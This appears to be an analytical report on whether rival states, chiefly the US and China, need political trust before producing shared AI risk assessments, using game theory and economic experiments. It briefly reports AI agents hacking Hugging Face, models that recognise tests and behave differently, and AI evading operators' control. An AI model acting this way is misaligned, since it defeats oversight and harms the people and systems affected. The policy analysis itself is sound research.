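# Does international cooperation on AI safety science need political trust first? Shared risk assessment among rival states

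## What shared risk assessment and political trust mean

In international cooperation on AI safety science, researchers and governments from different countries work together to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. One aim is a shared risk assessment, a description of a danger, its likelihood and its severity that several governments accept as a basis for decisions. The states with the most to contribute are rivals, and analysts disagree about whether rivals can produce such an assessment before they trust each other.

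In September 2026, while the United States and China were discussing an alert system for AI incidents, two analysts disagreed about whether trust had to come first. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes both. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, called the talks a success but said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), said that the alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". In Sun's view, it depends on both countries admitting that they are vulnerable to the same things. Within days, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports.

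### The dangers and the states that matter most

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Discussion between the United States and China mostly concerns a narrower set of risks: attackers might use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, AI systems might escape human control, and one state might mistake another's AI accident for an attack.

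*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Borders give little protection against misuse, because an attacker who cannot get help from an American model can try a Chinese one, or the reverse. Hass and Chan discuss this problem as "safety arbitrage" in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone in any country can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

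Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the swarm had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether they were facing an American accident or attack. Sun argues for the alert system largely because named contacts and agreed procedures could help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions in such a situation.

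American and Chinese analysts largely agree on what the dangers are. Sun names AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists cyber threats, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could cripple critical infrastructure. An article from CISS recommends organizing the official talks around the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report*. A risk assessment would also have to estimate how likely and how severe each danger is.

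The capable states are those whose companies or laboratories can build AI near the most advanced level, above all the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, the next closest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Britain, Japan and South Korea run AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and their scientists can contribute methods. But American and Chinese developers hold most of the unpublished knowledge about the strongest models, so if either country did not cooperate, an assessment would lack much of the evidence.

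### Four levels of shared assessment

Chen and Sun may disagree less than they seem to. Chen had the whole course of the talks in mind, including sensitive matters such as AI weapons and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one). Sun meant contact points, a way of classifying incidents and a procedure for emergencies. How much trust a government needs probably depends on how much it has to reveal, and some kinds of shared risk assessment require it to reveal much more than others.

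Signing a general statement reveals the least, because a government can declare that some kind of AI is dangerous, or that humans must stay in charge of it, without saying anything about its own laboratories. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle that humans should always control nuclear weapons, but they did not estimate a risk. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) treats this agreement as a foundation for later work.

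A government commits itself further when it accepts a joint review of published research. It reveals no secrets, because anyone can read the studies, but it accepts findings that its own officials did not write and that a rival can later quote against it. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to such a review. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. Yet Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, so a government can nominate an adviser without accepting the findings.

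In joint testing, scientists from different states examine AI models together, or run the same tests and compare results. This exposes how each side builds its tests and where its models fail. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and argues that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a similar worry about joint work on tools for checking models. Such work could help a rival by uncovering unknown properties, or could require each side to describe its existing technology.

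Governments reveal most when they disclose incidents or unpublished capabilities. An incident report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a rival learns from a report of a new capability what is possible and perhaps how far behind it is. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum, introduced in phases, where the two countries would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards.

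The order is rough. A week of joint testing would reveal more than notice of an incident that is already in the newspapers. Agreeing to an incident channel is closer to signing a general statement, because the channel reveals nothing until one side uses it to tell the other something it did not know. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily within reach for both countries and that the question was whether they would use it effectively.

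### Political trust, and what resembles it

Political trust is one government's belief that another will return its cooperation rather than exploit it. This follows the political scientist Andrew Kydd's 2005 definition, quoted in Wheeler (2008). Kydd defines mistrust as the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation than return it. Both are beliefs about what another government prefers.

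Some scholars think this definition leaves out too much. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that a partner who keeps promises only when it benefits from doing so is not really trustworthy, because trust involves expecting others to do what is right. This is a reasonable objection about what the word means. But for decisions about AI risk, a forecast of the partner's behavior is probably enough, since a government deciding whether to report a flaw mainly needs to know what the other side will do with the report.

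Trust between governments is different from trust in the body assessing the risk, which is the belief that the scientists and procedures behind an assessment are competent and independent. A government may accept a panel's findings while deeply distrusting a rival whose experts sit on it, or dismiss a panel it considers biased while getting on well with another state. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can take some of the politics out of talks on AI safety, but warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe "independent" expertise for their own ends.

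Sheehan describes another belief that people easily confuse with trust. Long talks can show whether the other side's officials have thought hard about a risk and worked to guard against it. This can build confidence in their understanding of the technology without settling what they intend. An American official could come away convinced that Chinese regulators know how to test for a dangerous capability and still expect Beijing to exploit any American restraint.

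Verification means checking what another state does without relying on its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Physical inspection of data centres is an example. Better checks reduce how much a government has to trust the other state. But verification suits rules better than assessments. Anyone can check a claim about a published study by reading the study. To check a claim that an unreleased model cannot help design a pathogen, outsiders need access to the model. Even then the result may mislead them, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore Consensus.

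Finally, two governments have a common interest when they want the same thing, whatever they believe about each other. The Singapore Consensus identifies "areas of mutual interest", work that rivals can share with little harm to their competitive positions, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for orders. Common interest does not guarantee cooperation. Sun's colleague Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that the United States and China understand the risks of AI and share many concerns about them, but that each judges every proposal by whether it would give the other an advantage.

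### Three claims and their predictions

The trust-first claim is that rival states cannot reach a substantive shared risk assessment until they trust each other. Chen's remark is a recent example, but the idea is older in relations between the two countries. In *How to Engage China* (The Diplomat, 2011), Tong Zhao drew on unofficial talks about nuclear weapons to argue that Americans tend to build trust through small, specific projects, while the Chinese tend to settle the political relationship first. Fifteen years later, Xiao finds the same difference, with Chinese diplomats more often seeing trust as a precondition of cooperation than as a product of it. But nationality is a poor guide to individual views. Chen works for an American firm, and Xiao and Sun both recommend limited cooperation that does not wait for trust.

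The scholarly version of the trust-first claim comes from *Before Hegemony* (Rathbun 2011), a study of American policy on the creation of the League of Nations and the United Nations. Rathbun concludes that trust came before these institutions and helps to explain them, contrary to the common view that states build institutions because they lack trust. But Rathbun means generalised trust, a leader's belief that others are on the whole trustworthy, which differs from one government's trust in a particular rival. The study therefore only partly supports the trust-first claim.

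The assessment-first claim is that work on a shared assessment can begin without trust and helps to create it. The reasoning comes from *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, which argues that a series of step-by-step agreements lets each side test the other's good faith at limited risk. A paper from CISS applies this to AI and suggests that exchanges between experts could over time "rebuild a minimal level of trust", enough to manage risks while political differences remain.

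The shared-danger claim is that rival states can cooperate without ever trusting each other, provided they recognise a common danger and have means of checking. Sun took this position on the alert system, though Sun had written in May that dialogue on the ethics of AI could help build trust. Hass and Chan write that reducing shared risks "does not require broad trust", and Sheehan calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" at this point. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests why danger might make up for a lack of trust. The worse the outcome of an AI race, the less certain a state has to be that its rival will cooperate, so even imperfect verification could suffice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accepts that extreme shared risks can move rivals to cooperate, but expects states to refuse limits on their own AI if they cannot be sure that others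 will accept the same limits. Both works concern restraint, which requires a state to give up more than agreeing on the size of a danger does.

The claims lead to different expectations about what rivals will do.

| | Trust-first | Assessment-first | Shared-danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a general statement | Rivals sign, and no decision changes | Rivals sign, and closer work follows | Rivals sign once both recognise the danger |
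| Accept a joint review of published research | Rivals send experts but do not act on the findings | Rivals accept findings while relations are bad, and trust then grows | Rivals accept findings on dangers they share, because they can check the sources |
| Test models together | Only states that trust each other do so | Rivals begin with narrow tests and widen them as each keeps its word | Rivals do so where they can protect their secrets, even when relations are bad |
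| Disclose incidents or unpublished capabilities | Rivals stay silent or report what is already public | Rivals disclose after a record of smaller exchanges | Rivals disclose when silence would cost them more, and go on distrusting each other |

All three claims are consistent with governments signing general statements, so a signature does little to show which claim is right. Joint testing or real disclosure between governments that clearly distrust each other would be strong evidence against the trust-first claim. A failure to cooperate is harder to interpret because distrust may not be the cause. A government that doubts the danger will do little about it even with a close ally, and a company's trade secrets can prevent a joint test between friendly governments.

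Deciding between the assessment-first and shared-danger claims requires knowing whether trust grew after the cooperation began, but trust is difficult to observe. If researchers infer trust from the cooperation itself, they make the trust-first claim impossible to refute, because they would then take every success as proof that trust already existed. Better signs include what officials say about the rival in private records that later become public, and whether they still demand checks after the other side has kept its word for some years.

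## Theory: how much trust cooperation needs

The trust-first, assessment-first and shared-danger claims disagree about how sure a government must be that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. Analysts can calculate this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have to invent the numbers, because nobody can measure what a government would give up to avoid a disaster, but the calculation still shows what reduces the need for trust and when no amount of trust is enough.

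### The assurance game

The usual starting point is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay together catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Jervis applied the story to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects another to leave does better to leave too. Talking about the suspicion makes matters worse by giving the others a reason to leave first.

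Suppose two governments each know something about a danger from AI, and each must decide whether to share it without knowing what the other will do. Each government ranks the results in the same way:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Government shares** | R = 3 (mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (being exploited) |
| **Government withholds** | T = 2 (exploiting) | P = 1 (mutual refusal) |

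Let p be the probability, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will share. Sharing is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and withholding is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Sharing is at least as good when p(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − p)(P − S), so the least belief that makes it worthwhile is

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here R − T is what a government loses by withholding from a partner that shares, and P − S is what it loses by sharing with a partner that withholds. Both equal 1 in the table, so the threshold is 1/2. A government should therefore withhold if it thinks the probability that its rival will share is below 1/2.

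Suppose the governments share only harmless information, such as results their scientists are about to publish anyway. A government that shares and gets nothing back loses little, so S rises to 0.8 and the threshold falls to 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. It can share even if it thinks the odds are five to one against the rival sharing.

A recognised danger can have the same effect. If S returns to 0 but both governments see mutual refusal as dangerous, so that P falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold is again 1/6. Low exposure and a recognised danger can therefore each replace much of the trust that cooperation would otherwise need. Jervis reached the same conclusion without arithmetic, arguing that cooperation is most likely when a state would not suffer greatly from being cheated but would if cooperation broke down. A state that can withstand being cheated can also wait to see what the other side does.

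High exposure, by contrast, raises the threshold. If being exploited would be ruinous, say S = −9, the threshold is 10/11. Jervis observes that a starving hunter may chase the rabbit despite trusting the others. A government considering disclosing an unpublished capability may be in a similar position.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply the same comparison of expected values to AI companies. They list trust as one of five things that favor cooperation. The other four are payoffs: a large shared gain, little to lose from being exploited, little to gain from exploiting, and a large shared loss if everyone refuses. They add that the payoffs affect trust too, because a company that can see that its competitor would gain from cooperating has more reason to expect the competitor to cooperate.

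### Two limits on what danger can do

The danger calculation is a favorable case because it assumes that harm follows only when both governments withhold. That fits the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, if an explanation from either side would clear things up. It fits misuse less well, since attackers need only one poorly protected model. Suppose instead that the danger lowers both governments' payoffs by 0.8 whenever at least one of them withholds. Then T is 1.2, P is 0.2 and S is −0.8, and the threshold is 1/2.8, or about 0.36. That is lower than 1/2, but more than twice 1/6. A shared danger can therefore replace more trust when one careful state is enough to prevent the harm.

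Both governments also have to recognise the danger. If only Washington sees mutual refusal as dangerous, its threshold falls to 1/6 while Beijing's stays at 1/2. Washington knows this, so it has less reason to expect Beijing to share. The shared-danger claim assumes some of the agreement that a shared assessment is supposed to produce. The claim should hold best for dangers that each government can discover for itself.

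Governments can also fail to notice that cooperation is possible. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares the outcomes if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both built, but leaves out the possibility that neither would.

### When no belief is enough

The formula holds only if R is larger than T. If a government gains more by exploiting a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if T is 4 and the other numbers in the table stay the same, a government gets 4 rather than 3 by withholding from a rival that shares, and 1 rather than 0 by withholding from a rival that withholds. It should withhold even if it is certain the rival will share, so in a single round no amount of trust makes sharing the better choice.

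Several writers argue that the race to build the most advanced AI is not really a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* treats a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as an assurance game with two stable outcomes, in which both states cooperate or both race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar view by counting the dangers that a race creates for its winner. It gives mutual restraint a value of 5, racing alone 3 and being left behind 0, with mutual racing somewhere between 0 and 3. On those numbers, the threshold (how likely a rival's restraint must be before a state does better by holding back too) is always below 3/5. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

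These arguments work only if leaders believe that winning would be dangerous. A president who thinks the country's own laboratories can win safely still prefers defecting while the rival cooperates (T) to mutual cooperation (R). Better relations with the rival will not change that preference, but evidence about the danger might.

Even then, trust may be necessary. If T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each government does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever its rival does. If both then learn that any refusal lowers each one's payoff by 0.8, T falls to 2.7, P to 0.2 and S to −0.8. Cooperating is now the better choice, but only for a government at least 77 percent sure that its rival will cooperate too. In this case, recognising the danger makes trust useful but does not remove the need for it.

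Repetition is another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the game with T = 4 continues indefinitely, and each government stops sharing for good once the other has withheld. Withholding now gains 1 point but loses 2 points in every later round, so sharing is rational if a government values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This works only if each side can verify whether the other shared and expects later rounds to matter. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress could make the situation more like a single round. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government may believe a rival's promise and still doubt that later leaders will keep it.

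### Gestures that change beliefs

Governments cannot see each other's preferences, so each has to judge by the other's actions whether it is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how costly signals, gestures that expose the sender to some loss, can help. Its central result is that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

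A gesture that carries little risk fails to build trust because trustworthy and exploitative governments would both make it. An exploiter loses nothing by giving a friendly speech and may gain a chance to exploit the listener later, so a sensible listener's beliefs stay the same. A gesture can also be so dangerous that even a trustworthy government will not risk it.

To illustrate how large a gesture must be to be useful, suppose each government sees a 30 percent chance that the other is trustworthy. Trustworthy governments have the payoffs in the table, and untrustworthy ones get 4 for exploiting. In a single exchange nobody shares, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 1/2. Now suppose the exchange has two steps, and each government takes sharing in the first as proof of good faith and cuts off a rival that withholds.

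| Part of the stakes in the opening step | Trustworthy government expects | Untrustworthy government expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.53 from sharing, 1.03 from withholding | 1.80 from sharing, 1.09 from withholding | Both kinds share, so sharing reveals nothing |
| Half | 1.25 from sharing, 1.15 from withholding | 1.45 from withholding, 1.40 from sharing | Only the trustworthy share |
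| Four fifths | 1.24 from withholding, 1.04 from sharing | 1.72 from withholding, 1.10 from sharing | Neither kind shares |

Only a middle-sized step distinguishes the two kinds of government, which with these payoffs means a step involving between about 47 and 60 percent of the stakes. A suitable step exists whenever the initial belief is above 1/6, so dividing the exchange into steps lowers the trust needed at the start, but some is still needed.

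Sharing harmless findings takes little trust, but it also builds little, because a state that planned to exploit its rival would share them too. This is a problem for the claim that shared risk assessment can come first. Exchanges about AI safety can probably build trust only if they eventually include things a rival could use, such as an unrepaired flaw in a government's own systems. The rival must also be able to see that the sender took a risk or gave up something valuable. If Beijing thinks Washington has handed over a testing method it no longer needs, Beijing learns little about American intentions.

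Scholars disagree about how often states can make gestures that involve enough sacrifice to be believed but are still safe to make. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, "offensive realists" think states must assume the worst about each other, while others think well-meaning states can usually find such a gesture.

A government can misread even a well-meant gesture. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which one side mistakes what the other has done. In these models, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. This is an argument for an incident channel even between governments that distrust each other, because a government can correct a mistake only if it knows the other side has made one.

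### What a rival's warning can convey

Governments assessing a danger also have to tell each other things the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between a sender who has information and a receiver who must act on it, when the two want somewhat different things.

In a simple model, a government has learned how dangerous a new training technique is, and a rival is deciding how much to slow down its own use of the technique. The danger is equally likely to be at any level between 0 and 1. The rival wants to slow down by exactly as much as the danger warrants, but the government wants the rival to slow down by 0.1 more because the government benefits competitively. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual slowdown and the one it wants, and both know about the bias of 0.1.

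Exact reports cannot survive in this situation. If the rival believed them, a government that found a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4. The rival would expect this and subtract something, which would give the government a reason to exaggerate more. Only a coarse message remains credible, such as "low" for dangers below some cut x and "high" for dangers above it. The rival responds to each message with the middle of its range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". At the cut itself, the government must have no reason to prefer one message over the other, so the response it wants, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between those two:

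x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3

The rival therefore slows down by 0.15 when it hears "low" and by 0.65 when it hears "high". With a bias of this size, no third message can be credible. For a general bias b, the cut lies at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches 0 when b is 0.25, and from that point on nothing the government says is credible. With a bias of only 0.02, five credible messages would be possible.

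The word "high" now covers everything from 0.3 to 1. A government that has discovered a danger of 0.9 cannot get its rival to slow down by more than 0.65, although both would be better off if it could. Reassurance is more precise, because "low" covers a narrower range and a government that wants its rival to slow down has little reason to say "low" falsely. American and Chinese warnings to each other about AI probably have this problem, given Xiao's observation that each country judges proposals by whether they would give the other an advantage.

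The difficulty comes from the difference in interests, so better relations help only if they make each side care less about gaining ground. Evidence that the receiver can check is more useful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a government that wanted its rival to slow down would show any proof that the danger was high, so the rival would take silence to mean that the danger was low. This reasoning fails if the rival does not know whether the government has any evidence, or if showing the evidence would reveal a secret.

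A joint review of published research avoids both problems, which gives it a clear advantage over official warnings about unreleased models.

### Expert networks

The discussion so far has assumed that each government knows what it wants. On technical questions officials often do not, and their expert advisers can influence their goals. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) uses the term epistemic community for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about causes and effects, standards for judging evidence, and a set of problems that they want policy to address.

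In Haas's account, specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. A crisis or a scientific discovery upsets the usual routines, and officials ask specialists what is happening. The specialists explain the causes and rule out some options, and officials then work out what is in their country's interest. If colleagues in another country give their own government similar advice, the two governments' policies may converge. Specialists who take posts in ministries or international secretariats can make their influence last.

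In the assurance game, experts could lower P for both governments at once by persuading each that mutual refusal is dangerous. Neither government would have to trust the other more. Scientists may also communicate more precisely than their governments can if they care more about understanding a danger than about their own country's lead, because they would then have a smaller bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense.

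The main objection is that governments choose which experts to hear. Haas acknowledges political research that assumes leaders defer to technical advice only when it serves ends they already have. Officials may consult experts to justify a policy, to excuse waiting, or to have someone to blame later. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts disagree, the decision tends to be political. A government that appoints only scientists who share its view of the rival brings its bias back into the exchange.

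Haas answers that leaders facing something new may not know which policy would serve them, and that experts brought in for political cover sometimes steer policy in a direction leaders did not intend. This is convincing for the period just after a shock, but less so once ministries and companies have large stakes in the outcome, as they already do in AI. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry found that agreement among economists after the Second World War was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas concludes from this and earlier studies that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what networks of experts can achieve.

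The evidence for the theory is also narrow. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most research has examined only groups of scientists and single cases. Such studies can show how experts influenced a decision, but they provide little evidence of how often governments ignore experts.

According to Haas, members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. An AI panel that publicly dropped a finding when new evidence contradicted it would give governments some reason to trust its assessments, even if they didn't trust each other.

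### When knowing more raises the danger

Models of technology races suggest that knowing more about each other does not always make rivals safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

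A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity differs from mistrust because it measures how much a team minds losing, regardless of what it expects the other to do.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

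| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | 5/12 |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low. A disaster then requires a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, and two evenly matched teams abandon safety altogether, however capable they are.

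The ranking can change when the teams are less hostile. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 7/9 if each team knows only its own capability and 2/3 if both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing where enmity and capability are low and more secrecy where they are higher, but they acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. "Decisiveness" is how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. Under the paper's formula, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6 and 88 percent at 20.

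Luck changes the conclusion about openness. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, evenly matched states gain too little from cutting corners, and openness prevents the risks that states take when they wrongly fear they are far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s, but they chose the cases themselves, so the cases cannot test the model.

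No one yet knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confident expectations of rapid progress as a sign that states see a race as decisive. In 2023 they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away and warned against hype. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected, which makes it harder to dismiss the more dangerous case, in which the race is decisive.

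Neither model lets the rivals make agreements, which matter most for cooperation. The rivals choose their safety levels once, their capabilities are fixed, and a disaster harms everyone equally. When agreements are possible, sharing knowledge can have the opposite effect. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes pacts in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides gain from keeping it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

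The race models are about knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas a risk assessment is mainly about danger. For some risks, scientists can describe the danger without revealing the capability. They could report how AI systems come to evade their operators' control, and how to test for it, without saying whose model did so or how capable it was. This is much harder for biological and cyber risks, because the capability is itself the danger.

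## Experiments and surveys on cooperation against a shared danger

Game theory predicts how governments would act if they weighed outcomes and probabilities carefully. To see how people act in practice, economists pay volunteers to play games in which a group can avoid a common loss only if its members give up enough money. The players are usually students and the sums are small, but the experimenter can change one condition at a time, such as how likely the loss is.

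### How likely the loss is

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, divided 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all their remaining money, with a probability of 90 percent in ten groups, 50 percent in another ten and 10 percent in the last ten.

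A fair share was €2 a round, or €20 in total. The table shows how much a student could expect to keep after paying that share in a group that succeeded, and after paying nothing in a group that failed.

| Probability of loss | Pays a fair share, group succeeds | Pays nothing, group fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
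| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Success was clearly worth the money only at 90 percent, and even there five of the ten groups failed. At that level the students were playing a version of the assurance game. They all knew the danger and could see each other's payments after every round, so the failures are evidence that recognising a common danger is sometimes not enough to produce cooperation.

The groups facing a 10 percent risk could expect to keep more money by doing nothing, so they did not act foolishly. The break-even probability was 50 percent because the precautions cost half of what each student had. If the precautions had cost only 2 percent, the break-even probability would have been 2 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on how likely an AI disaster is and still disagree about acting, if one expects the precautions to cost it much more.

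### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, withheld this information from some groups. In their experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool held fewer chips than a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost every member about €15.

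Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, after the students had made their decisions, a computerised wheel set the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips) or both.

| What the students did not know | Average pledge per student | Average purchase per student | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
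|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but bought about half as much. Of the 200 students who knew it, only two bought substantially less than they had pledged, but those two caused both failures.

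This is because a single chip can decide whether the group prevents the catastrophe. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and nine students have bought a total of 135 chips. The tenth can prevent the catastrophe by buying 15. Buying only 14 would save €1 but lose €15. Uncertainty about the damage barely affects this choice, because the loss still averages €15 and is never below €10.

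If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, a single chip will probably make no difference. Once the pool has reached 100, each further chip lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip's ordinary return adds €0.05, so a €1 chip returns €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the ten students together. The uncertain threshold therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to fill the pool to 200 but each student does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

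The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds cover a range of w chips, an additional €1 chip is worth 0.05 + 15/w euros to its buyer. That equals its price when w is about 15.8, so cooperation should be possible for narrower ranges and collapse for wider ones. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges centred on 150 chips, with 100 students for each range.

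| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Students who kept their pledge | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the target | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the other six groups bought enough for at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. The break comes between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the formula predicts. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012, so Barrett and Dannenberg probably reused the same groups, and the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

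In questionnaires after the 2012 games, fairness and trust mattered more to students who had known the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that these students trusted each other because each could see that the others had a strong incentive to keep their word. This supports the shared-danger claim, since the incentive came first and led to the trust. But the students answered after seeing what everyone had bought, so some of the trust they reported may have come from their success.

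### What this implies for AI

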